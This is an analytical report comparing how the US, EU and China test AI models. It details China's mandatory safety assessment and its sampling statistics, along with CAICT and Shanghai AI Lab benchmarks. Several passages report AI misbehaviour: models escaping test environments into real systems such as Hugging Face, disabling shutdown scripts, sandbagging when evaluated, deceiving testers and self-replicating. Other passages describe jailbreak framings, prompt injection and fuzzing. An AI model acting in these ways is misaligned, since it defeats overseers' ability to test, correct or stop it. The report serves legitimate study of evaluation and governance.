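CAISI had access to models before the executive order, and that access does not depend on the classified threshold. Under the first agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic promised access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer. According to the AI Law Wiki (2026), CAISI announced agreements on 5 May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before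 release. Meta was in neither group, although the White House invited it to the August meeting on the framework.

These agreements cover a broader range of risks than the order, because the order's threshold concerns hacking, whereas CAISI also works on biological and chemical risks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the page for CAISI under its new name, calls the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. That description is hard to reconcile with a framework in which several agencies share the review and companies were still asking in September whom to approach.

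CAISI can download open-weight models and test them without an agreement. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and also published its weights, and NIST now lists the model among CAISI's work. With the weights, testers can run a model on their own computers for as long as they like, without the provider's filters, and can retrain it to see whether it still refuses the same requests. They may therefore have more freedom with a Chinese open-weight model than with an American closed one, though they usually cannot get the open-weight model before the public does.

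### The European Union: training compute

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers). A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, while the same model trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 and exceeds it. The count also includes later training and the computation used to generate artificial training data.

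The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the AI Office can hear of a model before its training is finished. In the notice, the company may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, based on other evidence such as benchmark results and the number of business users in the EU. The rules also cover open-weight models and models from companies based outside the EU (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

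Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the company's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. Notification does not itself start an evaluation. The Office can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and the request must give reasons and set a period for access. Before requesting access, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal testing.

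An API lets officials do roughly what a paying customer can do, which is enough to measure many abilities and to try jailbreaks. Source code can show them how the company built and tested the system. The article does not mention weights, and a company might dispute whether "technical means" covers them. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act sets aside no time for this, and a company does not have to delay a launch while the Office decides whether to evaluate the model.

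Hungary's proposal to put EU safety teams inside the laboratories would partly solve this problem, because staff on site could follow a model through development without waiting for a document request to fail. But it would need many more people than the AI Office has, and a team that spends months inside a company may become less critical of it. Companies that offer similar access voluntarily can also withhold it. Martino Lena recounts that Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators.

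### What each trigger misses

How a company releases a model can decide whether a system covers it:

| | China's registration | US framework | EU systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public chatbot** | Covered if it could sway opinion or mobilise people | Covered above the secret threshold, if the developer agrees | Covered above 10^25 operations |
| **Sold only to businesses** | Depends on whether the output reaches the public | Same as a public chatbot | Same as a public chatbot |
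| **Used only inside the company** | Exempt | Developer may ask for a review, but the access period depends on a planned release | Unclear |
| **Open weights** | No rule on publication; public services built on them are covered | Excluded, according to press reports | Same as a public chatbot |

The Act's duties generally apply to models on the EU market, so it is unclear whether they cover models used only internally. The Act's preamble exempts some purely internal uses, but also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

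China requires registration only for models that reach the public, so a powerful model that its developer keeps in-house is exempt. Such a model can do damage even if nobody outside the company uses it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so from a test environment, and a Chinese company running a similar experiment would not have had to register first. But the exemption does little to weaken control over what chatbots tell the public, and it spares universities and ordinary businesses a lot of paperwork.

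The US trigger measures ability directly, which is more informative than counting users or arithmetic steps, but it measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is mediocre at hacking would stay below the threshold. The order's reported wording about "national security risks" might cover such a model, and CAISI might examine it under an agreement, but neither is certain.

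A compute threshold is easy to check and hard to dispute, and it can be applied before anyone has tested the model. Its weakness is that developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. The usual estimate puts that at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of leading closed models of the time. The Commission can designate smaller models to cover such cases, but only if someone notices them.

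A modest-sized model that a company trains for biology and uses only in its own laboratory could escape all three triggers.

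## China's required safety assessment: how it is written and scored

Before a company opens a chatbot to the public in China, it has to test the model against a list of 31 risks and submit the results to the CAC, the internet regulator. For the main test, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model and needs acceptable answers to at least 90% of those. It also has to check the training data and show that the model refuses harmful requests without refusing ordinary ones.

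### The standard and its authors

The test first appeared in TC260-003, a technical document that the standards committee TC260 released in February 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a revised version in April 2025 as the national standard GB/T 45654-2025.

The Chinese text of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) lists 41 organisations that drafted it. They include the national cybersecurity emergency response team, a research institute of the police ministry, and Tsinghua and Peking universities. They also include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI, which develop AI and are themselves subject to the test. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), Baichuan and SenseTime had helped draft the 2024 document. Two more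 of the 2025 drafters, NetEase and RealAI, sell services that help other companies comply, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*.

Developers know which checks are practical, so there is good reason to include them in the drafting. But they also benefit from pass marks that their models can already reach. Neither document explains why 90% is good enough, and the figure stayed the same in 2025 although models had improved greatly.

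The 2025 standard dropped TC260-003's advice that companies be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and that they watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. TC260-003 had attached no test to this advice. The revision also dropped the rule against building on another company's unregistered model. It added requirements such as regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and security updates for models that run on phones and other devices.

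Most of the numbers have less formal weight than they did in TC260-003. The sample sizes and the pass marks for refusals were requirements there, but the current standard puts them in an appendix of "reference" methods. Its main text includes the 90% pass mark and a 5% limit on bad content in any source of training data.

### The 31 risks

The standard sorts the risks into five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

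| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violations of "socialist core values"** | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| **Discrimination** | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health | 50 |
| **Commercial violations** | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| **Infringement of other people's rights** | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy | 20 |
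| **Unreliability in sensitive services** | 2 | Seriously wrong or useless medical or financial answers | 20 |

The first group mixes political control with harms that many other countries also try to prevent. Three of its risks are political: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, damaging the country's security or image, and encouraging separatism or social instability. Three others are terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, and violent or pornographic content. The last two, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, are broad enough to cover either kind.

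The fifth group applies to services where mistakes are especially harmful, such as medical information, psychological counselling, finance and the control of machinery. For these services, an answer that doesn't help the user can fail even if it contains no serious error.

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850 concern the first two groups. The company can divide the remaining 870 or more among the risks as it likes.

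### The procedure and its numbers

The State Administration for Market Regulation text gives these sample sizes and pass marks:

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Each data source, before and after collection** | Random sample, no fixed size | No more than 5% bad content |
| **Training data, checked by people** | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
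| **Training data, checked by software** | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| **Model's answers, checked by people** | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| **Model's answers, checked by software** | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% acceptable |
| **Questions the model should refuse** | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| **Questions the model should answer** | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

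The pass marks are the same as in the older TC260-003. The main difference in sampling is that TC260-003 set its minimums for the training data as a whole instead of for each type of data.

**Checking the training data.** Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, commercial supplier or open dataset, the company samples it and rejects the source if more than 5% of the sample falls under any of the first 29 risks. The two reliability risks do not count at this stage. After collection, the company samples the data again, filters everything it plans to use and then runs the two checks in the table. The software check may have a higher mark because similar software has already filtered the data. A set of one billion documents could still meet the 96% mark with 40 million bad ones in it.

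The company also needs licences or collection records for its data, and consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Chinese lawyers said the rules on tracing data and protecting copyright are hard to enforce, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise based on the 2024 draft. A company might hide data that breaks the rules.

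The question bank has to cover every language the service supports and every kind of content it produces. The company updates the bank at least monthly and writes its own instructions for judging the answers. The standard contains no sample questions or model answers, so two companies could mark the same answer differently. Companies also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which they update weekly and use to filter data and check answers. The list has to cover only the first two groups of risks.

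An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. People mark one sample of the answers, and software such as keyword filters or classifiers (models that sort text into categories) marks another. The pass mark applies to what the model produces before any outside filter removes or replaces it. A finished chatbot with such filters may therefore give fewer unacceptable answers than the model gave in the test.

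**Testing refusals.** The questions that the model should refuse cover the first two groups of risks, with at least 20 questions for each risk. A model tested on a sample of 300 passes if it answers no more than 15 of them.

**Testing against over-refusal.** A model could do well on the earlier tests by refusing almost everything, since a refusal rarely contains any of the risks. The last test is meant to prevent this. Its questions cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and national heroes, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A chatbot that refuses every question about Chinese politics should fail. But the company decides which political questions go in this test's question bank and which go in the bank of questions the model should refuse. The developer of a specialised model can also leave out topics outside the model's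 field if it moves them to the refusal bank.

### Who runs the test and who checks it

Under TC260-003, a company that tested its own model instead of hiring an outside agency needed signatures from its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal side. One person could sign in two of these roles. The company could report that it had not met some requirements, but had to explain why. The current standard has no equivalent section on signatures or on how to write the report.

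People in the industry told Bit Wise in 2024 that almost every company ran its own tests. Some companies pay for help with the paperwork. A ChinaTalk writer posed as a student start-up and received quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) from online vendors. One vendor promised to write the documents in 15 working days while the start-up improved the model, and expected the official review to take about four months.

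Regulators then check the company's work. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in that city, describes two rounds:

1. The company sends the provincial internet regulator its assessment report, keyword list, test questions and other documents, along with test accounts for the model.
2. The provincial regulator reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and tries again.
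3. The national regulator reviews the documents a second time and carries out its own technical review before the company receives a registration number.

Some test accounts have the company's additional content filters switched on, and others have them switched off. Officials can therefore tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter around it, which they could not learn from the company's score alone.

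The questions officials ask are secret. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports conflicting accounts from lawyers who had guided companies through the process. Some said provincial regulators ran their own tests, while others said the regulators only forwarded the documents to Beijing. The Guangzhou guide supports the first account for its own province, but practice may differ elsewhere. Some lawyers also said the CAC had outsourced testing to organisations they did not name. All the lawyers expected content to be the main concern.

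Regulators often expect more than the published minimums for an application, so a company that meets them can still fail the official checks. Bit Wise reports that NetEase advised companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. ChinaTalk cites a Wall Street Journal report of question banks containing 20,000 to 70,000 questions.

### What the sampling can detect

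A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to catch a model that often gives bad answers. A model that answers only 80% of such questions acceptably has practically no chance of reaching the pass mark of 900. The result is much less certain for models near the pass mark.

Suppose a model would give acceptable answers to 89% of all the questions that could have gone into the bank. It should fail, but the result depends on which 1,000 questions the company happens to draw. On average the model will get 890 right, with a standard deviation of

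√(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11) ≈ 9.9

A score of 900 is therefore only about one standard deviation above the average, so the model will reach it roughly one time in six. Conversely, a model with a true rate of 91% will fail by chance about one time in eight.

The standard reduces the risk of a lucky pass by requiring two checks, one by people and one by software. If each check uses a separate random sample and they are equally accurate, the 89% model passes both only about one time in 36. But the standard does not forbid using the same 1,000 questions for both, and the second check then adds little protection against a lucky draw. The standard also does not limit how often a company can repeat the test. With a one-in-six chance each time, the model would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in four attempts.

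The refusal tests are less precise because their samples are smaller. A model that refuses 94% of the questions it should refuse will still pass more than one time in four.

Rare failures are a different problem. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one in a sample of 1,000 is

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

The testers would see nothing wrong more than nine times out of ten. They would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. Yet a service that handles a million similar prompts a day would produce about 100 such answers in that time.

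A model can pass even if it gives a dangerous answer during the test. Every unacceptable answer counts equally, so a recipe for a nerve agent counts the same as a rude remark about someone's job, and the model is allowed 100 such failures. The score is also an average across all the risks. In a bank of 2,000 questions with 20 on each of the less heavily tested risks, a model could fail every question on nine of those risks and still score 91% if it answered the rest acceptably.

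### What the questions leave out

Even with larger samples, the test would find only the failures that its questions bring out. Bit Wise points out that the standard does not require testers to try jailbreaks. It gives an invented example in which a model refuses a direct question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but answers when the user claims to be studying foreign misinformation about them. Bit Wise adds that Chinese chatbots on the market do not fall for such simple tricks. Still, a good score on the question bank shows little about how a model would cope with a determined attacker. Companies also have to monitor what users type after launch, and a separate standard on machine learning covers deliberate attacks.

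The company also knows the questions in advance. The standard encourages developers to improve their models using a bank of questions that produce risky answers, and it does not require them to keep those questions separate from the assessment questions. A developer could therefore train its model on the test. The regulators' own secret questions help guard against this because they serve as a held-out test.

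The test largely leaves out dangerous abilities. Its list of 31 risks does not name hacking or biological weapons. A company could include questions about them under terrorism, national security or the ban on other illegal content, but it does not have to. Such questions would mainly show whether the model refuses to answer. They would not measure how well it can hack, which the simulated network attack did measure for Kimi K3.

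Agents present a similar difficulty because they can cause damage without writing anything objectionable, for instance by sending a payment to the wrong account. ChinaTalk doubts that keyword lists and fixed question banks can control systems that browse the web and operate other software.

The assessment can show that a chatbot usually avoids the listed kinds of content when users ask direct questions, and that it still answers most ordinary questions. It can expose a careless developer or a model with a widespread problem. A pass is weak evidence about rare failures and resistance to jailbreaks, and almost no evidence about what a hacker could do with the model.

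### The argument over political content

Critics object that the test makes censorship part of AI safety. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes control of information as a core design requirement of the Chinese system. The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) tried Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model would not evaluate Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, or explain what happened on 4 June 1989, and suggested changing the subject. It gave a detailed answer when asked to evaluate Donald Trump.

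That comparison shows that the model treats the two subjects differently, but not how much this test contributed to the difference. Developers also respond to other laws and to the regulators' secret questions, and a model can learn caution from its training data. HRIC itself cites a study by Meta's Oversight Board of ten leading models, some from outside China. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries and 14% of those involving more permissive ones.

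The text of the standard is stronger evidence for the critics. It treats damage to the country's image as a security risk and places it in the most heavily tested group. Bit Wise calls political censorship the "bottom line" of the standard because the keyword list and the questions that a model should refuse cover only the first two groups of risks. This describes the priorities fairly but overlooks the other risks in those groups. Nine of their 17 risks concern discrimination, and the three plainly political ones account for 150 of the 1,130 questions that the standard assigns to particular risks. The regulators' own tests may give politics more weight, but outsiders cannot measure it.

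The best reply to the critics is that the assessment covers more products than any other pre-launch test in the three systems, and that much of it deals with ordinary harms. Small companies have to meet the same standard as large ones such as Alibaba. The CAC had registered 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 30 June 2026 the total was 988, with another 598 applications registered under the lighter *dengji* procedure, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*.

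The standard gives users some protections unrelated to politics. Its test questions cover privacy, defamation and bad medical advice. It also requires companies to provide a way to complain and a setting, no more than four clicks from the main screen, that stops them from training on a user's conversations. If a service is suitable for children, parents must be able to limit its use. A government could keep all of these protections without the political censorship.

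But the number of registrations shows how widely China applies the test, not how well the test protects people. The reply is also weakest on the most severe dangers. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese regulators rarely emphasise weapons or loss of control, and that officials have responded little to leading Chinese companies' poor results on tests of these risks. Even for ordinary harms, the combined score makes the benefits hard to judge. A model that protects privacy badly but handles politics carefully can get the same 90% as one that does the reverse. A separate pass mark for each group of risks would reveal the difference, and companies already have to sort their questions by risk.

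## China's voluntary state-backed benchmarks

A company can register a chatbot in China without anyone testing how well the model hacks, whether it deceives people or what it does when it controls other software. Chinese state bodies test for some of this through voluntary benchmarks. CAICT, the better known of the industry ministry's two testing institutes, has published results since 2024. The other institute began work on a rival benchmark in July 2026. State-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai have studied extreme risks in more depth than either institute.

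### CAICT's benchmark, from 2024 to version 2.0

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 with the industry alliance it manages. The original version had three parts: content safety, resistance to attacks, and safety in applications. It also had a few questions about more unusual dangers, which CAICT labelled "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity".

Those questions soon dropped out of the published results. ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, an issue of a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, followed the benchmark up to mid-2025. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested nine models that handle images as well as text, and seven language models, against various attacks, including prompt injection, which slips malicious instructions into a model's input. The next quarter's results covered only hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact.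 Ding concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, then found that he had missed a detailed test of coding models. But AI Safety in China also says the benchmark narrowed in 2025, because CAICT published results from it only on hallucinations and coding security that year.

CAICT gave reasons for this choice in a November 2025 report, which AI Safety in China summarised. The report proposed ranking risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked as a medium priority because they are fairly mild but common. Loss of control over a very advanced AI ranked as "medium-low" because it would be extremely severe but CAICT thought it unlikely in the near term. The report omitted chemical, biological and nuclear risks, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed them in public. CAICT also observed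 that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, whereas Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with Chinese law, policy and values.

Less than three months later, on 10 February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which moved it towards the foreign approach. The new version kept the three original parts and added three more:

- **Frontier safety**, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.
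- **Scenario safety**, for models used in industries such as energy, finance and transport.
- **Agent safety**, for AI agents and the platforms that run them.

### Sign-up, test batches and certificates

CAICT announces a batch of tests and invites companies to register, and the industry alliance helps recruit participants. For the first batch of 2026, CAICT planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

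A certificate from CAICT has no legal force and can't replace registration with the internet regulator. It also may not be for a model. The 2026 batch included tests of the platforms on which companies develop models, of the AI functions in smartphones, and of tools that use agents to automate security work. Another test was called "AI coding autonomy rate", which sounds more like a measure of ability than of safety. Customers therefore need to check which product a company's certificate covers and what CAICT tested it for.

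Because sign-up is voluntary, companies that expect a bad result can stay away, which can also make the market look better than it is. Open-weight models are an exception, because CAICT can download and test them whether or not the developer wants a test. Its most revealing published results come from these models.

### The coding test

In July 2025 CAICT released risk ratings for 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Most of the detailed results are anonymous, but since only four models did better than medium, at least five of the nine Qwen models must have rated medium or worse.

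The test covered both accidents, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware. CAICT divided it by the kind of work the model does:

| Task | What the model does | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| **Text to code** | Writes a program from a description | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
| **Code to code** | Rewrites an existing program | Models resisted 53.7% of malicious requests |
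| **Code to text** | Explains a program | Some errors, but less potential for misuse |

When testers used more advanced prompts to get around the models' defences in the text-to-code tasks, the models refused less than 40% of the time.

The 32.7% is an average for a single attempt, but a real attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 70% of the time (1 − 0.673³ ≈ 0.70). The true figure is probably lower, because a model that fails at a difficult request once is likely to fail at it again.

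This figure also mixes a safeguard test with a capability test, because the model has to both accept the request and write working code. A model that accepted every request but wrote malware that crashed would get a good score, and its next version could score worse just because it was better at programming. The refusal rates, which don't have this problem, are better evidence of the developers' work on safeguards, and they suggest that the developers did not work very hard on them.

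CAICT's test also does not show how dangerous these models would be in a long attack. Writing one piece of malware is a small part of breaking into a company, and the simulated network that UK AISI and CAISI used for Kimi K3 required 32 steps. CAICT's test comes closer to measuring whether an amateur could get something harmful out of a model in an afternoon. That is a reasonable concern for downloadable models, since amateurs gain the most from them.

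### Hallucinations, reasoning, agents and flattery

CAICT also tested 15 models for hallucinations. All had rates above 10%, with large differences between them, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Hallucination tests usually contain questions that are likely to make a model invent something, and harder questions produce a higher rate, so these rates don't show how often Chinese chatbots give false answers in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more useful than the rate itself, but it is of little help to customers unless they know which model had which rate.

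Several other findings in CAICT's November report concern reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group examined DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. They called this a new type of content risk. A company that checks only final answers would miss this content, which many chatbots let users read. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200%, or tripled, when testers tried to lure it into misbehaving. ChinAI gives no starting figure, and a rise from 1% to 3% would be much less alarming than one from 20% to 60%.

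The report also included a Peking University finding that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree made R1 reason without stopping, and that random garbled characters could do the same. An attacker might use such prompts to tie up a company's computers. The official question bank probably wouldn't reveal this flaw, because nothing in the prompt or the output is objectionable.

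CAICT's first results of 2026 were for on-device agents, which operate a phone or similar device for its owner. The agents rarely produced harmful text, but many could not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks. AI Safety in China gives no figures, so the severity of the problem is unclear. The pattern is what one would expect if companies had trained their models mainly to pass tests of the text they produce. An agent can avoid every forbidden topic and still follow instructions on a web page to delete its owner's files.

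The most recent results, which CAICT published on 5 November 2026, concern sycophancy, the tendency to go along with users when they are wrong. CAICT tested whether models stuck to the facts, their own judgement and their principles. TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) reports that the 26 models gave in 9.4% of the time on average, and the worst 25.5% of the time. Fourteen models were above 10%, eleven were below 5% and only one was in between, so the average describes hardly any of them. The size of the gap between the two groups suggests that developers can largely fix sycophancy if they try.

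### What CAICT has announced but not reported

By April 2026 CAICT had published no results for the new frontier category, which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It had published none for the industry-specific tests either. AI Safety in China noted that the tests CAICT had announced for the first half of the year covered only part of version 2.0, and that it was unclear when the rest would follow.

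The November sycophancy results don't fill this gap. Sycophancy is somewhat like deception, because a model may abandon a better first answer to tell users what they want to hear. But frontier researchers worry about a different kind of deception, in which a model hides its abilities from a tester or conceals what it has done. A model could do both and still be very firm with mistaken users. The 2025 coding test is closer to the frontier category because it measured misuse for hacking, but it predates version 2.0.

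Part of the explanation may be commercial. A bank choosing a customer-service chatbot will want to know how often it makes things up. It probably won't ask for a certificate on loss of control, and a developer has little reason to raise the subject. The law doesn't give developers a reason either. In an interview that ChinAI describes, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explained that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular attack exercises and relies mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government.

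### The industry ministry's second benchmark

On 13 July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, the ministry's other institute, invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for large models. It argued that existing frameworks could not meet complex safety needs and that industry needed a standardised testing platform to help with compliance. Applications were due the next day, Chen reports, so the centre may well have already lined up most of its partners.

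The benchmark is to have six dimensions:

- **Content safety:** whether the model produces forbidden or harmful material.
- **Value alignment:** whether its answers fit the values that the testers have chosen.
- **Robustness:** whether it still behaves properly when inputs are unusual or hostile.
- **Fairness:** whether it treats groups of people differently without good reason.
- **Privacy protection:** whether it leaks personal data.
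- **Trustworthiness:** whether what it tells users is true.

These dimensions are to cover 31 specific risks in five categories. The national standard behind registration also has 31 risks in five groups, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence, especially as the centre wants to support compliance. Most of the dimensions also have an obvious counterpart in the standard. Fairness matches its group on discrimination, for instance, and privacy is one of the rights it covers. However, none of the six dimensions clearly matches the standard's group for commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and none of the standard's risks corresponds to robustness. The centre may have taken the 31 risks from the standard and used the six dimensions as a way of scoring them, but press reports of the notice do not confirm that the two lists of risks are the same.

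If they are the same, a company could use the benchmark to rehearse for registration. The company would also get a harder test than the standard requires, because the centre plans to combine automated attacks with human review. One of the centre's methods, *fuzzing*, comes from software testing. A program produces huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones cause a failure. For a chatbot, it might take one forbidden request and reword it, misspell it, translate it or hide it inside a story, thousands of times over. Stress testing puts the model under extreme conditions, such as very long conversations. People then need to review the results, because software often can't tell whether an odd answer is harmful.

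Fuzzing would address two weaknesses of the official assessment, which doesn't require any jailbreak attempts and samples only 1,000 questions at a time. Software can send far more prompts and so find rarer faults, but it tends to search near its starting examples. If those examples all concern forbidden speech, fuzzing will find many new ways to elicit forbidden speech but none to elicit information about biological weapons.

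None of the six dimensions covers hacking ability, deception of testers or loss of control, so the new benchmark is narrower than CAICT's version 2.0, at least as described. Because the partner companies will know what is in the test, the centre would need to withhold some questions from them for the scores to mean much.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the centre had finished the benchmark or tested a model with it. CAICT based its sycophancy test partly on a 2026 framework for evaluating AI safety in the industry and information technology sector, the ministry's own field. If the centre follows the same framework, its results could eventually be comparable with CAICT's.

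Chinese benchmarks also often stop being updated after launch. Of three that Ding checked in mid-2025, only CAICT's was updated regularly. The public code for Flames, a value-alignment test that Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University released in November 2023, had not changed since that December. The benchmarking group SuperCLUE had last added models to its safety test in January 2024, though it later worked with a research institute of the police ministry to build a separate security benchmark that includes jailbreaks. Relying on an old benchmark can do harm because attackers have moved on to other methods.

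### Benchmarks from state-backed laboratories

Researchers have tested for risks that the ministry's institutes have mostly not covered. The broadest benchmark, ForesightSafety Bench from the Beijing AI Safety Institute, divides AI safety into 94 risk dimensions. It covers seven basic areas, as well as robots and other AI with a physical body, the use of AI in science, effects on society and the environment, catastrophic and existential risks, and eight industries.

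The Beijing researchers tested more than twenty leading models and found weaknesses in all these fields. They singled out risky actions that agents take on their own, scientific misuse, physical AI, social risks and catastrophic risks. China's required assessment hardly covers these areas.

The benchmark can't test each of its 94 dimensions in much depth, though. It has tens of thousands of items, or a few hundred per dimension. That is enough to check how a model responds to questions about helping a rogue AI escape, for example, but finding out whether the model could actually do it takes a realistic environment and many hours of testing. The institute has also published the benchmark online, which allows others to check its work but lets developers train on it.

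Shanghai AI Lab has chosen fewer risks and studied them in more detail. In July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that writes the AI Safety in China newsletter, published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets two thresholds: a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, and a "red line", which marks an intolerable danger. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment.

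The lab then tested recent models in seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation because they were good at changing people's minds, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. No model crossed it for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. The researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

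A later edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), made several of these tests harder. It added an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Another experiment tested whether agents drift into unsafe behaviour as they save their own memories and acquire new tools. The researchers also watched the agent OpenClaw on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tested self-replication when resources were scarce. They also proposed and tested countermeasures, which CAICT's published results generally lack.

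The "no red line" finding dates from mid-2025 and quickly became outdated. So did the conclusion of PACEbench, a hacking benchmark that Shanghai AI Lab built with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. PACEbench judged earlier tests too easy, so it used networks of several machines, did not tell the model which were vulnerable, and included real defences. The seven models tested could exploit some simple flaws but did much worse on the larger networks, and none got past a web application firewall, a common filter for blocking attacks on websites. PACEbench concluded that then-current models were not yet a significant threat in real cyberattacks. By the following July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The benchmark's design may still be sound, but anyone relying on its conclusion would have to run it again on current models.

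A laboratory can study deception or self-replication without waiting for companies to sign up, but unlike a testing service, it has no obligation to test the next model once it has published its paper. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, have proposed a permanent centre for assessing the risks of open-source AI, which would bring together industry, safety experts and regulators and unify their methods. They worry that open models' abilities could jump suddenly and that China lacks good ways to assess these models or track their spread, though they don't think open models urgently need regulation today. AI Safety in China describes their plan to sort models by ability and how widely they have spread, with the strictest treatment for very capable models that could do serious harm if misused.

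### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

The standards committee TC260 has also begun to write about these risks. It released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, after publishing the first version in 2024 and the second in 2025. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC guided the work, and two bodies connected with it were among the contributors.

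TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* lists risks and countermeasures but sets no pass marks. It sorts the risks into three classes: flaws in the technology itself, dangers from how people use it, and wider effects on society, including the possible loss of human control over AI. Its scope is broad even for *anquan*, a word that means both safety and security. Version 3.0 (2026) counts other countries' export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

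Some of the new material deals with events of the past year. TC260 warns that a model may break rules to complete a task, obtain permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after an order to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
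- Some noticed that they were in an evaluation and then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some escaped from a test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores.

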